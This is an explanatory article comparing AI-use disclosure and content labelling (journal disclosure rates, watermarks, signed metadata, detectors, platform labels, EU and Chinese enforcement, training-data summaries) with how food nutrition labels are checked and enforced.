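Only about 0.1 per cent of journal articles disclose AI use, according to He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in early 2026. He and Bu used language models to sort the rules for authors at 5,114 leading journals, with people settling disagreements. In January 2025, 1,529 of the journals had no rule on AI use that the researchers could find. Of the 3,585 that had one, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure.

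They then estimated how much AI text had appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. Their main method works on groups of papers and cannot show whether a single paper contains AI text. Suppose that the word "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of abstracts written by people and 11 per cent of those written by a chatbot. If it appears in 3 per cent of this month's abstracts, the estimate would be that 80 per cent were written by people and 20 per cent by AI (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3). He and Bu did this for all adjectives at once and checked the trend with three other methods.

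The estimated share of AI text grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. If disclosure rules made authors reformulate by using less AI text, the share should have grown more slowly in journals with rules.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for phrases that might be disclosures, and had a language model check whether each was about help with writing. They found 76 disclosures. The disclosure rate started at 0.01 per cent in early 2023. Even in early 2025, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

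The 0.1 per cent is easy to misread, because some of the authors who disclosed nothing will have broken no rule. More than half of the papers came from 2023, when many authors had finished writing before chatbots or the rules arrived. Some journals take disclosures in a cover letter or an online form, which readers of the paper never see. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and they could not tell AI-polished grammar from whole generated paragraphs. Their sample also leans heavily towards open-access journals, whose papers were easier to download.

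Bradford interviewed Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* in *The Scientist*. Glynn praised the researchers' use of several methods but objected to their gentle explanation that authors were being cautious when they didn't disclose their AI use, because they feared for their reputations. He said, "I would describe it as a lie," and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest.

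A later study of engineering found much more disclosure. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew a random sample of 12,866 articles, including subscription articles, and read every stored document that his search flagged. One article from 2023 disclosed AI help with the writing. The share rose to 1.1 per cent in 2024 and 3.7 per cent in 2025. Most of the disclosures came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. In 2025, 7 per cent of Elsevier's articles had one, against 2.2 per cent at MDPI, 1.4 per cent at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar thinks Elsevier's large share also explains much of the gap between his results and He and Bu's, because their downloads would have missed most of Elsevier's subscription articles.

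Publishers can see what authors disclosed in every submission, including rejected papers. The medical publisher BMJ Group made AI disclosure compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found that only 1,431 of the 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 of its journals over the following months, or 5.7 per cent, disclosed AI use. Of those, 87 per cent said that it was to improve the writing. They compared this with earlier studies that put AI use at between 28 and 76 per cent. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap between use and disclosure, because surveys tend to ask whether a researcher uses AI at all, and a regular user may not have used it on the paper submitted.

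The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared authors' declarations of AI use with the text they submitted. Evanko and Di Natale ran the AI detector Pangram on manuscripts sent to the association's ten journals, and it flagged 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) relays *Nature*'s report that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, although the association required it. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36 per cent of abstracts, and authors disclosed AI use in 9 per cent of all submissions.

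In late 2023, the association also banned reviewers from using AI. Flagged reviews then fell from 46 in a quarter to 34 before rising again.

### Why one conference got 64 per cent

The 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026 that contained a statement look as if they come from a different world.

| Papers | How authors were asked | Share that disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals, early 2025 | Most journals had a rule | 0.43% |
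| Engineering articles, 2025 | Varied by publisher | 3.7% |
| JAMA Network submissions, May 2025 | Questions on submission | 4.2% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | Compulsory disclosure | 5.7% |
| AACR submissions, first half of 2025 | Compulsory disclosure | 9% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | In the paper or a checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 submissions | Separate section encouraged | 64% |

Timing explains part of the difference. Authors wrote their ICLR papers in 2025, and a survey by the publisher Wiley, which Cokyasar cites, found that the share of researchers using AI tools in their work rose from 57 per cent to 84 per cent in the year to August 2025, so more of them had AI use to disclose. But the cancer journals were also receiving papers in 2025, and their disclosure rate was 9 per cent.

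The field probably matters more. People who build language models have less reason to be embarrassed about using one, and Mohapatra and Pruthi cite research showing that quantitative and experimental fields, such as computer science, are more open to both use and disclosure. ICLR also posts submissions online, including rejected ones, so authors must expect strangers to read the paper alongside its disclosure statement.

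A form that asks about AI use helps, but less than one might expect. Elsevier's engineering articles had about five times Wiley's rate of disclosure in the same field and year. But the thirteen JAMA Network medical journals have made authors answer questions about AI since 2023, and Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that only 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts declared any use. The rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent over twenty months. Even a compulsory declaration can go unanswered. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) recounts a study by Gonsalves at King's Business School in London, in which 74 per cent of students left the compulsory AI declaration on their coursework cover sheet blank. In interviews, students cited unclear rules and fear of academic consequences, and said that filling it in felt like admitting to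 plagiarism.

### When disclosing pays

A small model helps to make sense of these rates. Suppose a producer who has used AI cares only about the consequences. Disclosing has a cost, *L*, such as lost readers or a lower chance of publication. Staying silent risks a penalty, *F*, with some probability, *p*, of being caught. The producer discloses when

L < p × F

Take a researcher who had a chatbot draft two sections of a paper. Getting it published is worth 100 points to her. She thinks that a disclosure would lower her chance of acceptance from 30 to 25 per cent, so disclosing costs her 5 points. If the journal catches her, she loses the paper and some of her reputation, worth 150 points together. She puts the chance of that at 2 per cent, so silence costs her 3 points on average, and she stays silent. The journal has three ways to change her mind:

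| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2% × 150 = 3 | Stay silent |
| The journal catches more people | 5 | 5% × 150 = 7.5 | Disclose |
| The journal bars offenders for years | 5 | 2% × 400 = 8 | Disclose |
| Reviewers stop marking disclosures down | 1 | 2% × 150 = 3 | Disclose |

The numbers are invented, but disclosing does hurt many authors. Experiments have found that it lowers trust across many kinds of work, and *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which manuscripts with a disclosure received lower ratings. The drop was largest when AI had generated content and smaller when it had made minor edits. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* also examined 15 policy documents from 10 publishers, conferences and other bodies. The documents set detailed duties for authors but gave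 reviewers little guidance on how to treat a disclosure fairly, so few journals seem to have tried the approach in the last row of the table.

The model also predicts that if disclosing polishing does an author almost no harm and disclosing drafting does a lot, most statements will be about polishing, as they are at the BMJ journals and at ICLR. Disclosing light use may even help the author. In an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues that Mohapatra and Pruthi describe, readers gave their highest marks for clarity to abstracts labelled as written by a person and edited by AI. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about who had written it. A statement made in advance can also protect an author whose paper a detector wrongly flags as AI-written.

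A researcher who discloses that she used AI to translate her paper reveals that English is not her first language, and some reviewers may hold that against her. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures about language help until the review is over.

The model leaves out honesty. If authors cared only about consequences and thought nobody checked, none of them would disclose a use that put them at a disadvantage, yet some do. It also leaves out confusion. Staiman, who says he has trained over 30,000 researchers, reports in The Scholarly Kitchen that many are unsure what they have to declare, and that some don't notice when software such as Microsoft's Copilot has helped them. A bigger penalty will not make someone declare a use she doesn't know about. He also reports that authors often ignore the rules because journals rarely check, which the model represents with *p*. However, his company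 sells services to these authors, and he opposes the use of detectors.

The same calculation applies to companies. Suppose the French newspaper expects a label on its flood picture to cost €1,000 in lost readers, and expects a fine of €20,000 if a regulator notices an unlabelled one. Labelling is cheaper only if the chance of being noticed is above 5 per cent. The maximum fine of €15 million has little influence on an editor who thinks that no regulator is checking.

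### Is silence bad news?

An older theory, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out separately around 1981, predicts that silence should not last even without a regulator. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each may post its score or keep quiet. If nobody posts, diners assume the average, 50. The two best restaurants gain by posting, so they do. Diners now know that the quiet ones average 30, so the restaurant with 50 posts too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 also posts. Only the worst is left, and diners can infer its low score from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

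Unravelling requires several conditions. Diners have to know that every restaurant has a score, notice when one is missing and draw the right conclusion. Posting a score has to be cheap, and restaurants must not be able to post false ones. The food market did not meet all of these conditions before nutrition labels became compulsory. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets and found that nearly all the low-fat ones carried a voluntary nutrition label, while many of the fattier ones did not, so unravelling had started and then stopped. When the law made every bottle carry a label, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers had not fully worked out what a missing label meant.

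AI disclosure is further from the conditions, because a paper without a statement may come from an author who has nothing to declare. Suppose that 30 of 100 papers were written with AI and 3 of those declare it. Of the 97 papers without a statement, 27 used AI, or 28 per cent. A reader who had guessed 30 per cent beforehand learns almost nothing from a missing statement, so leaving it out does an author no harm. If 27 of the 30 declare it instead, only 3 of the 73 papers without a statement used AI, about 4 per cent, and a missing statement becomes good evidence that a paper was written without AI. An author who hides AI use therefore gains more when most others declare theirs.

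For unravelling to start, the authors with the best news would have to disclose it. If readers prefer human work, those are the authors who used no AI. They can write "no AI was used", but so can authors who did use it. The restaurant with a score of 90 can post an inspector's grade, while the author has only her own word.

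## Checking and enforcing labels

Diners trust a restaurant's inspection grade because someone other than the owner has looked in the kitchen. Few food labels are checked that way. American companies work out the figures on their own Nutrition Facts panels, and the FDA does not approve the panels before the food goes on sale. But a shopper, competitor or official who doubts a figure can buy the product and have a laboratory test it. A laboratory can't check an AI disclosure this way, so anyone checking one has to look for other evidence.

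### Twelve boxes of cereal

The FDA lets each company choose how to arrive at its figures, although it recommends laboratory analysis. FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) explains how the agency checks the result. Officials choose a lot, such as one day's production of a cereal, and take one box from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases. A laboratory mixes the 12 boxes into one *composite sample* and measures the nutrients in it. Mixing evens out the differences between boxes, since one may hold more raisins than another. The laboratory then compares its figure with the label:

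Ratio = (laboratory value ÷ label value) × 100

The ratio that passes depends on the nutrient. The guide's own examples show the three tests:

| Nutrient | Ratio needed to pass | Label | Laboratory | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins, minerals, protein or fibre that the company added | At least 100% | 6 mg of vitamin C | 4.8 mg | 80% | Fails |
| The same nutrients when they occur naturally in the food | At least 80% | 6 mg of vitamin C | 4.8 mg | 80% | Passes |
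| Calories, sugars, fat, saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium | No more than 120% | 6 g of fat | 8 g | 133% | Fails |

The FDA gives natural nutrients more leeway than added ones, because a company controls how much vitamin C it adds to a drink, while the vitamin C in an orange depends on the weather and the soil. The tests also cover only errors that hurt shoppers, such as less vitamin C or more fat than the label states. The FDA usually accepts reasonable errors in the other direction.

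### How accurate the labels are

The best public figures on label accuracy are old. *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two rounds of FDA tests, each on 300 randomly selected products. In 1994, 87 per cent of the nutrient values were within the allowed range, and in 1996, 91 per cent were. Those results are fairly good for a system in which companies calculate their own values, but in 1994 a panel with 14 values would still have had nearly two outside the allowed range on average.

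The errors were concentrated in a few nutrients. In 1994, 48 per cent of samples were out of range for vitamin A, 48 per cent for vitamin C and 32 per cent for iron. Two years later the figure for vitamin C had fallen to 12 per cent, while the other two had barely changed.

From 2000 to 2006 the FDA tested another 1,651 products and found violations in 24 per cent. Inspectors had often picked these products because something was obviously wrong, such as a candy bar whose panel listed no fat or sugar, so the figure is a poor guide to food in general. Four of the ten infant formulas tested lacked nutrients that the law requires.

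Dietary supplements seem to be worse. In 2023 Pieter Cohen and colleagues published tests of 25 brands of melatonin gummies, a sleep aid, in the medical journal JAMA. According to MDedge, a medical news site, 22 of the 25 were inaccurately labelled, and one contained no melatonin, only 31.3 milligrams of the cannabis compound CBD. The other products contained between 74 and 347 per cent of the declared amount. *How much melatonin are patients receiving in over-the-counter products?*, by Robbins, gives the same range. At the top of that range, a gummy labelled 3 milligrams would contain more than 10.

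The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement industry group, replied in *JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies* (2023) that the study's method was flawed and that it confused products for adults with products for children. The study also used a stricter test than the FDA's, counting a gummy as accurate only if its melatonin content was within 10 per cent of the declared dose. A gummy with 130 per cent of the declared dose fails that test, but the FDA's rule for added ingredients sets a minimum, and makers often put in extra because melatonin breaks down on the shelf. The study's figure of 22 inaccurate labels out of 25 therefore overstates how many gummies broke the law, though a parent giving one to a child would still want to know about the extra melatonin.

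### Two injunctions in ten years

The FDA stopped testing random samples after the 1990s, and its officials told GAO that they lacked the money and had other priorities. The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015) summarises the work of Lisa Heinzerling, a Georgetown law professor, on the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry. She found that the department had apparently given up random sampling too, dropped its requirements for laboratory tests and left much of the oversight of labels to the companies.

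Inspections did not make up for the missing tests. Between 2001 and 2007 the number of American food firms under the FDA rose from about 51,000 to more than 65,000. The number inspected each year rose from about 14,700 to a peak of about 18,000 in 2004, then fell to about 14,600 by 2007. In 2007 inspectors visited fewer than 100 of the tens of thousands of foreign firms that sell food to the United States. The FDA tells inspectors to look at three or more labels on each visit, but it kept no reliable count of how many they looked at. Looking at a label is also a much weaker check than testing it. In 2006 the Center for Science in the Public Interest accused the FDA of misleading Congress by claiming to have checked 28,000 labels. The group said that inspectors had only checked whether the package had a Nutrition Facts panel (FoodIngredientsFirst, 2006).

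When the FDA found a violation, it usually sent a letter. From 2002 to 2007 it sent 463 warning letters that mentioned food labelling, more than half of them to makers of dietary supplements. It also turned away about 2,500 imported product lines a year with labelling violations. Tougher action against food already on sale was rare. GAO counted 21 seizures and two injunctions from fiscal year 1998 to 2007. One injunction, against the bakery Natural Ovens, came after 20 years of violations and nearly three years after a warning letter. The number of letters later recovered from a low point, rising from 26 in 2009 to 72 in 2011 by GAO's count.

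In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use Heinzerling's account of this record to argue that people who want "nutrition facts for AI" have copied the panel without asking who checks it. They repeat the figure of 48 per cent for vitamins A and C but leave out the finding that 87 per cent of values were within range. Officials hardly ever punished anyone, yet most of the numbers were about right. One likely reason is that honest labelling is cheap, because a company pays for one analysis and prints the result on a million boxes. Another is that people outside the government can check the figures.

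### Rivals, shoppers and a Mexican warehouse

American law gives competitors more power than shoppers to challenge deceptive labels. Under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, a company can sue a competitor whose deceptive claims cost it sales. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as "Pomegranate Blueberry" that was more than 99 per cent apple and grape juice and 0.3 per cent pomegranate. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that POM could sue even though FDA rules allowed the name. A jury sided with Coca-Cola in 2016, though Shen and colleagues count the suit as successful.

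Shoppers cannot sue under federal food law, so they sue under state laws against unfair business practices. These cases are expensive and can fail because of the FDA's testing method. In 2014 the magazine Consumer Reports tested six samples of a Whole Foods yogurt labelled as having 2 grams of sugar and found an average of 11.4 grams. Buyers sued in several states. A federal court in Texas dismissed the combined case in 2016 because the buyers had not shown a violation by the FDA's method, which requires testing 12 units. Heinzerling wants Congress to let citizens sue directly for violations of federal food law. She also wants agencies to stop assuring people that labels are accurate, and thinks shoppers should read a food label as sceptically as a contract drafted by a stranger.

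Mexico relies more on inspectors, and Shen and colleagues mention signs of stricter enforcement there. In 2021 the consumer agency, Profeco, pulled about 130,000 packs of instant noodles from sale, partly over misleading claims about their contents. In January 2022 it seized 380,000 boxes of Kellogg's cereal from a warehouse because they had cartoon characters on them, which Mexico bans on products that carry its black warning octagons. A rule that inspectors can check by looking is much easier to enforce than one that requires a measurement, and both are easier to enforce than a rule about how something was made.

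### Nothing to put in the test tube

Suppose an official suspects that AI wrote an unlabelled article about a flood. The sentence "The river rose two metres overnight" is the same whether a reporter or a chatbot wrote it. Collecting twelve copies from twelve newsagents would not help either, because they all contain the same text. Sugar from genetically modified beets presents a similar problem, because no test can find the altered genes in it.

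An investigator can look for a watermark that the AI company hid in the content, a signed record of the file's history, or statistical patterns that a detector can recognise. Each method can fail, and someone trying to hide the content's origin can defeat the first two.

### Watermarks

When a chatbot writes, it usually has several acceptable choices for the next word, and a watermark uses that freedom. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the division changes with every word according to the one before it. The program leans slightly towards green words. Readers notice nothing, because "big" and "large" are both fine. Someone with the key can count the green words. A human writer, who knows nothing about the lists, lands on green about half the time.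 The test statistic is:

z = (G − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Here *n* is the number of words and *G* the number of green ones, and *z* measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. Suppose that the leaning makes 65 per cent of the chatbot's words green:

| Text | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | z | How often a human text would score this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text, 200 words | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | Less than once in 50,000 |
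| Chatbot text, 40 words | 20 | 26 | 1.9 | About once in 25 |
| The 1,000-word flood article after editing | 500 | 590 | 5.7 | Less than once in 100 million |

The flood article keeps its watermark because 600 of its AI words survived the editing. Of these, 65 per cent, or 390, are green, and the 400 words that people wrote add another 200 green words by chance. The short text is harder to check. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens (words and word fragments), or about 150 words, from watermarking.

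Anyone can remove this kind of watermark by rewriting the text with a second program that doesn't add one, since the new words no longer follow the key. Translation has the same effect. The watermark is also weak in text that allows little choice of words, such as a list of chemical elements. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computer can switch the watermark off.

Companies can have commercial reasons not to label AI-generated content. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it, partly because nearly a third of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use the service less if it had a watermark and its rivals did not. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was marking images and audio and said it would extend this to text as standards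 matured.

Image watermarks are more durable. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes across all the pixels, and these usually survive cropping and compression. But in 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that damages such marks without information about how a company made them. When they tested it on several leading schemes, the highest detection rate afterwards was 43 per cent.

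Each company also holds the key to its own watermark, so a picture editor with a suspicious photograph has to try Google's tool, then OpenAI's, and so on. Companies that sign the Code must offer a detection tool, free in most cases. The February 2027 deadline for making these tools work together is meant to spare editors from having to try each one.

### Signed metadata

When a program saves a picture under the C2PA standard, it computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds the list of edits and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes a single pixel without signing again, the fingerprint no longer matches the file.

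A file's manifest is hard to tamper with but easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites discard the metadata when they compress a file. *Drowning in AI Slop* tested this by uploading AI pictures and videos to four social media platforms and downloading them again where possible. Most of the original marks were gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file, where the next website could find it.

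A genuine seal can also be attached to false contents. In 2025 a photographer found that he could use a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued and suspended the service.

Some companies add a visible mark. *AI Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of Snapchat, which puts a small ghost icon on pictures from its own AI. Cropping the picture removes the icon.

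Nearly all these failures leave AI content without a detectable mark, so a mark is good evidence that AI made the content, but a missing mark is evidence of very little. A food inspector who finds no peanut protein in a biscuit can conclude that it contains little or no peanut, but an editor who finds no watermark in a photograph can't tell whether it came from a camera, came from an AI system that doesn't add marks, or had its mark removed.

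### Detectors

A detector needs no cooperation from the AI company. Developers train it on many thousands of human and AI texts to score new texts, then choose the score above which it flags a text as AI-generated. With a lower threshold, it catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text.

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones, and withdrew it within six months. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average the detectors attributed 61 per cent of the essays to AI, because their plain vocabulary resembled machine writing.

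The best detectors are now far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one on several kinds of writing, from news to product reviews. Pangram, the detector that Mohapatra and Pruthi and the cancer research association used, almost never flagged human writing as AI or missed AI text. It was the only one of the four that could keep wrong accusations below 0.5 per cent without missing more AI text, even on very short passages and text altered by "humanizer" software to hide its origin. A school that uses another detector may therefore get much worse results, and detectors tuned to today's chatbots need updating as new ones appear.

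Images, sound and video are harder to check. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, collected deepfakes that people had circulated online in 2024. The leading free detectors scored lower on these than on older test sets, with a standard measure of accuracy falling by 45 per cent for images, 48 per cent for audio and 50 per cent for video. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

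Careful people also struggle to identify AI content. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, three researchers with long experience of AI content examined 500 posts and often disagreed at first. They found no clear sign of AI in five posts that turned out to carry a platform's AI label.

Companies that sign the Commission's code do not have to offer a detector for content that has lost its mark, because the available tools do not yet meet the AI Act's standards. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, adds that there are still no agreed tests for comparing these tools.

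### When a flag is wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong about half of the texts it flags, if AI texts are rare. Take one that catches 95 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones, and run it on 10,000 texts:

| | A tenth are AI texts | A hundredth are AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI texts flagged (95%) | 950 | 95 |
| Human texts | 9,000 | 9,900 |
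| Human texts flagged (1%) | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 950 ÷ 1,040 = 91% | 95 ÷ 194 = 49% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second, human texts outnumber AI texts by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on human texts produces as many flags as a high detection rate on AI texts. A better detector reduces the problem but does not remove it. If it caught 99 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of human ones, 96 per cent of its flags would be right in the first column and 67 per cent in the second.

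An AI detector can estimate AI use across a whole field more reliably than it can judge a single paper. The cancer research association's detector flagged 23 per cent of abstracts in 2024. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human abstracts, at most one of those 23 percentage points comes from wrong flags, so the total is fairly sound. But a journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject some honest authors, and could not tell which.

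A laboratory that gets a surprising sodium result can test a second composite sample, and random errors will tend to cancel out. Running an AI detector on the same paper again does not help much, because it gives the same answer, including any mistake. An editor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the author's drafts or a conversation about the paper.

### Songs that leave a trace

The French music streaming service Deezer identifies AI-generated songs with its own detector instead of relying on uploaders to disclose them. Since June 2025 it has tagged albums that contain fully AI-generated songs, and it also keeps those songs out of its automatic recommendations. Spotify, by contrast, announced in September 2025 that it would show AI credits supplied by artists and their record labels.

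Deezer can do this because AI music, unlike text, often contains something to test. Popular song generators produce a sound wave by expanding a compressed version of it, and Deezer's researchers showed in 2025 that this step leaves small, regular peaks in the sound's frequencies. Listeners can't hear these peaks, but software can detect them. Like the altered DNA in genetically modified sweetcorn, they are a result of how the product was made.

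Detection also suits Deezer because so many of its uploads are AI-made. By November 2025 it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all uploads, and the numbers have grown since. At that share, about 98 per cent of the flags from the detector in the table above would be correct. Deezer has a financial motive too, because it found that most streams of these songs were fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians.

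Deezer's researchers described the method's limits in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025). One of their detectors scored 99.8 per cent in testing, but they warned that altering the audio could fool such a tool and that it might miss songs from generators it was not trained on. A generator's makers could also remove the peaks. The tag covers only songs that AI made entirely, so a song gets no tag if AI wrote just the lyrics or generated just the drums.

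### Who enforces Article 50

The EU's AI Office in Brussels polices the developers of general-purpose models. *Market surveillance authorities* in each country, the kind of body that also checks toys and electrical goods, do most of the work of enforcing the label rules. Many countries were slow to set up these authorities. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Four days after the rules took effect in August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor.

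The complaints continued in October, when critics faulted the Commission for enforcing the Act slowly and giving the job few resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, not labelling (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The duty to label is four months old, and companies that make older systems have had to mark their output only since Wednesday, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

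When an authority does take up a case, a watermark alone does not prove a violation. Suppose a reader complains that the French newspaper's flood article has no label, and the authority finds the watermark using the AI company's detection tool. The newspaper can still claim the exemption for reviewed text. According to Paul, Weiss, the guidelines require an editor with relevant competence, do not count a spell-check or a cursory sign-off as review, and cancel the exemption if AI substantially edits the text afterwards. The Code also expects publishers who sign it to document how they review. So the authority would ask for the newspaper's records, much as an organic inspector asks a farmer for receipts. The newspaper would be in trouble if it had kept none, but the authority might not detect invented ones.

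The picture would be a simpler case, because an editor's review does not excuse an unlabelled deepfake. But the authority would still have to show that the newspaper published it after 2 August, because older material needs no label, and that a business posted it, because the rules exempt private individuals. If the picture had lost its marks before it reached the newspaper, the authority might not be able to show that AI made it.

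Readers can complain about a missing label, but Shen and colleagues note that the AI Act itself gives them no explicit right to sue over it. American shoppers are in the same position under federal food law.

### Testing the platforms

Most people see AI pictures on social media, where often only the platform has the software to find a mark. The AI Act does not require sites that only host other people's posts to label AI content. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so.

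The researchers behind *Drowning in AI Slop* tested how well this works. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 resulting files from a new account and came back a day later to see which had labels:

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
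| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

The test should have been easy, because 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark that nobody had tried to remove. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. Files from OpenAI's tools had signed metadata and a watermark, and Instagram and X labelled them, but TikTok and YouTube missed them all. Luma's files had a visible logo but no hidden mark. YouTube still labelled the video and Instagram the picture, so those two platforms are probably using detectors as well. The test used one account and one prompt on one day, so it is too small to rank the platforms with much confidence.

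This is still an improvement. In a similar test earlier in 2026, which the researchers cite, the news site Indicator found that YouTube labelled about half the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14 per cent. Labelling works less well for material whose makers have something to hide. The researchers searched for words like "war" and "flood" and found deepfakes, two-thirds of which were unlabelled. Of the deepfakes in the sample with known view counts, half had been viewed at least 160,000 times.

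*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that most platforms respond to an undeclared AI post by adding the label themselves, and only a few go further. Uploaders therefore risk little by not disclosing, since the worst likely outcome is the label they would have had anyway. Platforms may also label posts wrongly. YouTube, which introduced its own detection system in May 2026, lets creators remove a label that the system applied, but not one based on stronger evidence, such as signed metadata.

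Chinese law makes a similar distinction. If a platform finds an AI mark in a file's metadata, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares AI use, the notice reads "possibly" AI-generated. If the platform has found only traces of AI, the notice reads "suspected". By contrast, a European "AI" icon does not show whether the label is based on a signature or a guess.

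Chinese officials also enforce their rules in campaigns, with a list of targets and a deadline. The Cyberspace Administration of China began one against the misuse of AI in April 2025, and missing labels were among its targets. Two months later it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 posts. In February 2026, after the labelling rules had taken effect, it announced penalties for more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 posts in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content. These figures are far higher than any for the FDA's enforcement of food labels, but they don't measure how many unlabelled posts stayed up.

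## What developers disclose about training data

A reader learns from a label on the flood picture that AI made it, but not which images the generator was trained on. The French newspaper has its own reason to ask about training data, because the company behind the chatbot that drafted the flood story may have trained its model on decades of articles copied from the newspaper's website. The newspaper's best starting point is the training data summary, the AI disclosure closest to an ingredient list, although neither California nor the EU requires developers to rank the data sources by size.

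### Twelve topics and a template

California's AB 2013 covers generative systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites, covering twelve topics listed in section 3111 of the California Civil Code. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use, but it does not exempt small companies. A company that retrains someone else's model enough to change its performance also counts as a developer, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

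The EU's rule covers general-purpose models, including open-source ones. Developers must fill in a form that the European Commission published in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

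| Topic | California | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, and the websites that supplied the most scraped content |
| Amount | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three size ranges for each type of content |
| Copyright | Whether the data include protected material or are all in the public domain | How the developer respects owners who have opted out of data mining |
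| Bought or licensed data | Yes or no | Yes or no, and the type of content |
| Personal data | Whether the datasets include any | Whether the developer trained on its users' data, and from which services |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data and first used them | Latest collection date, and the period of any web scraping |
| AI-generated data | Whether the developer used any | The same, with the names of the models that produced them |
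| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | How the developer removed illegal content |

The EU form is more useful to the newspaper because developers must name websites they scraped. They list the top 10 per cent, measured by how much content they took from each. A developer that scraped two million sites would list 200,000, and the newspaper could search the list for its own address. A small company would list only 1,000. If the newspaper finds its address, it learns that the developer used some of its content, but not which articles.

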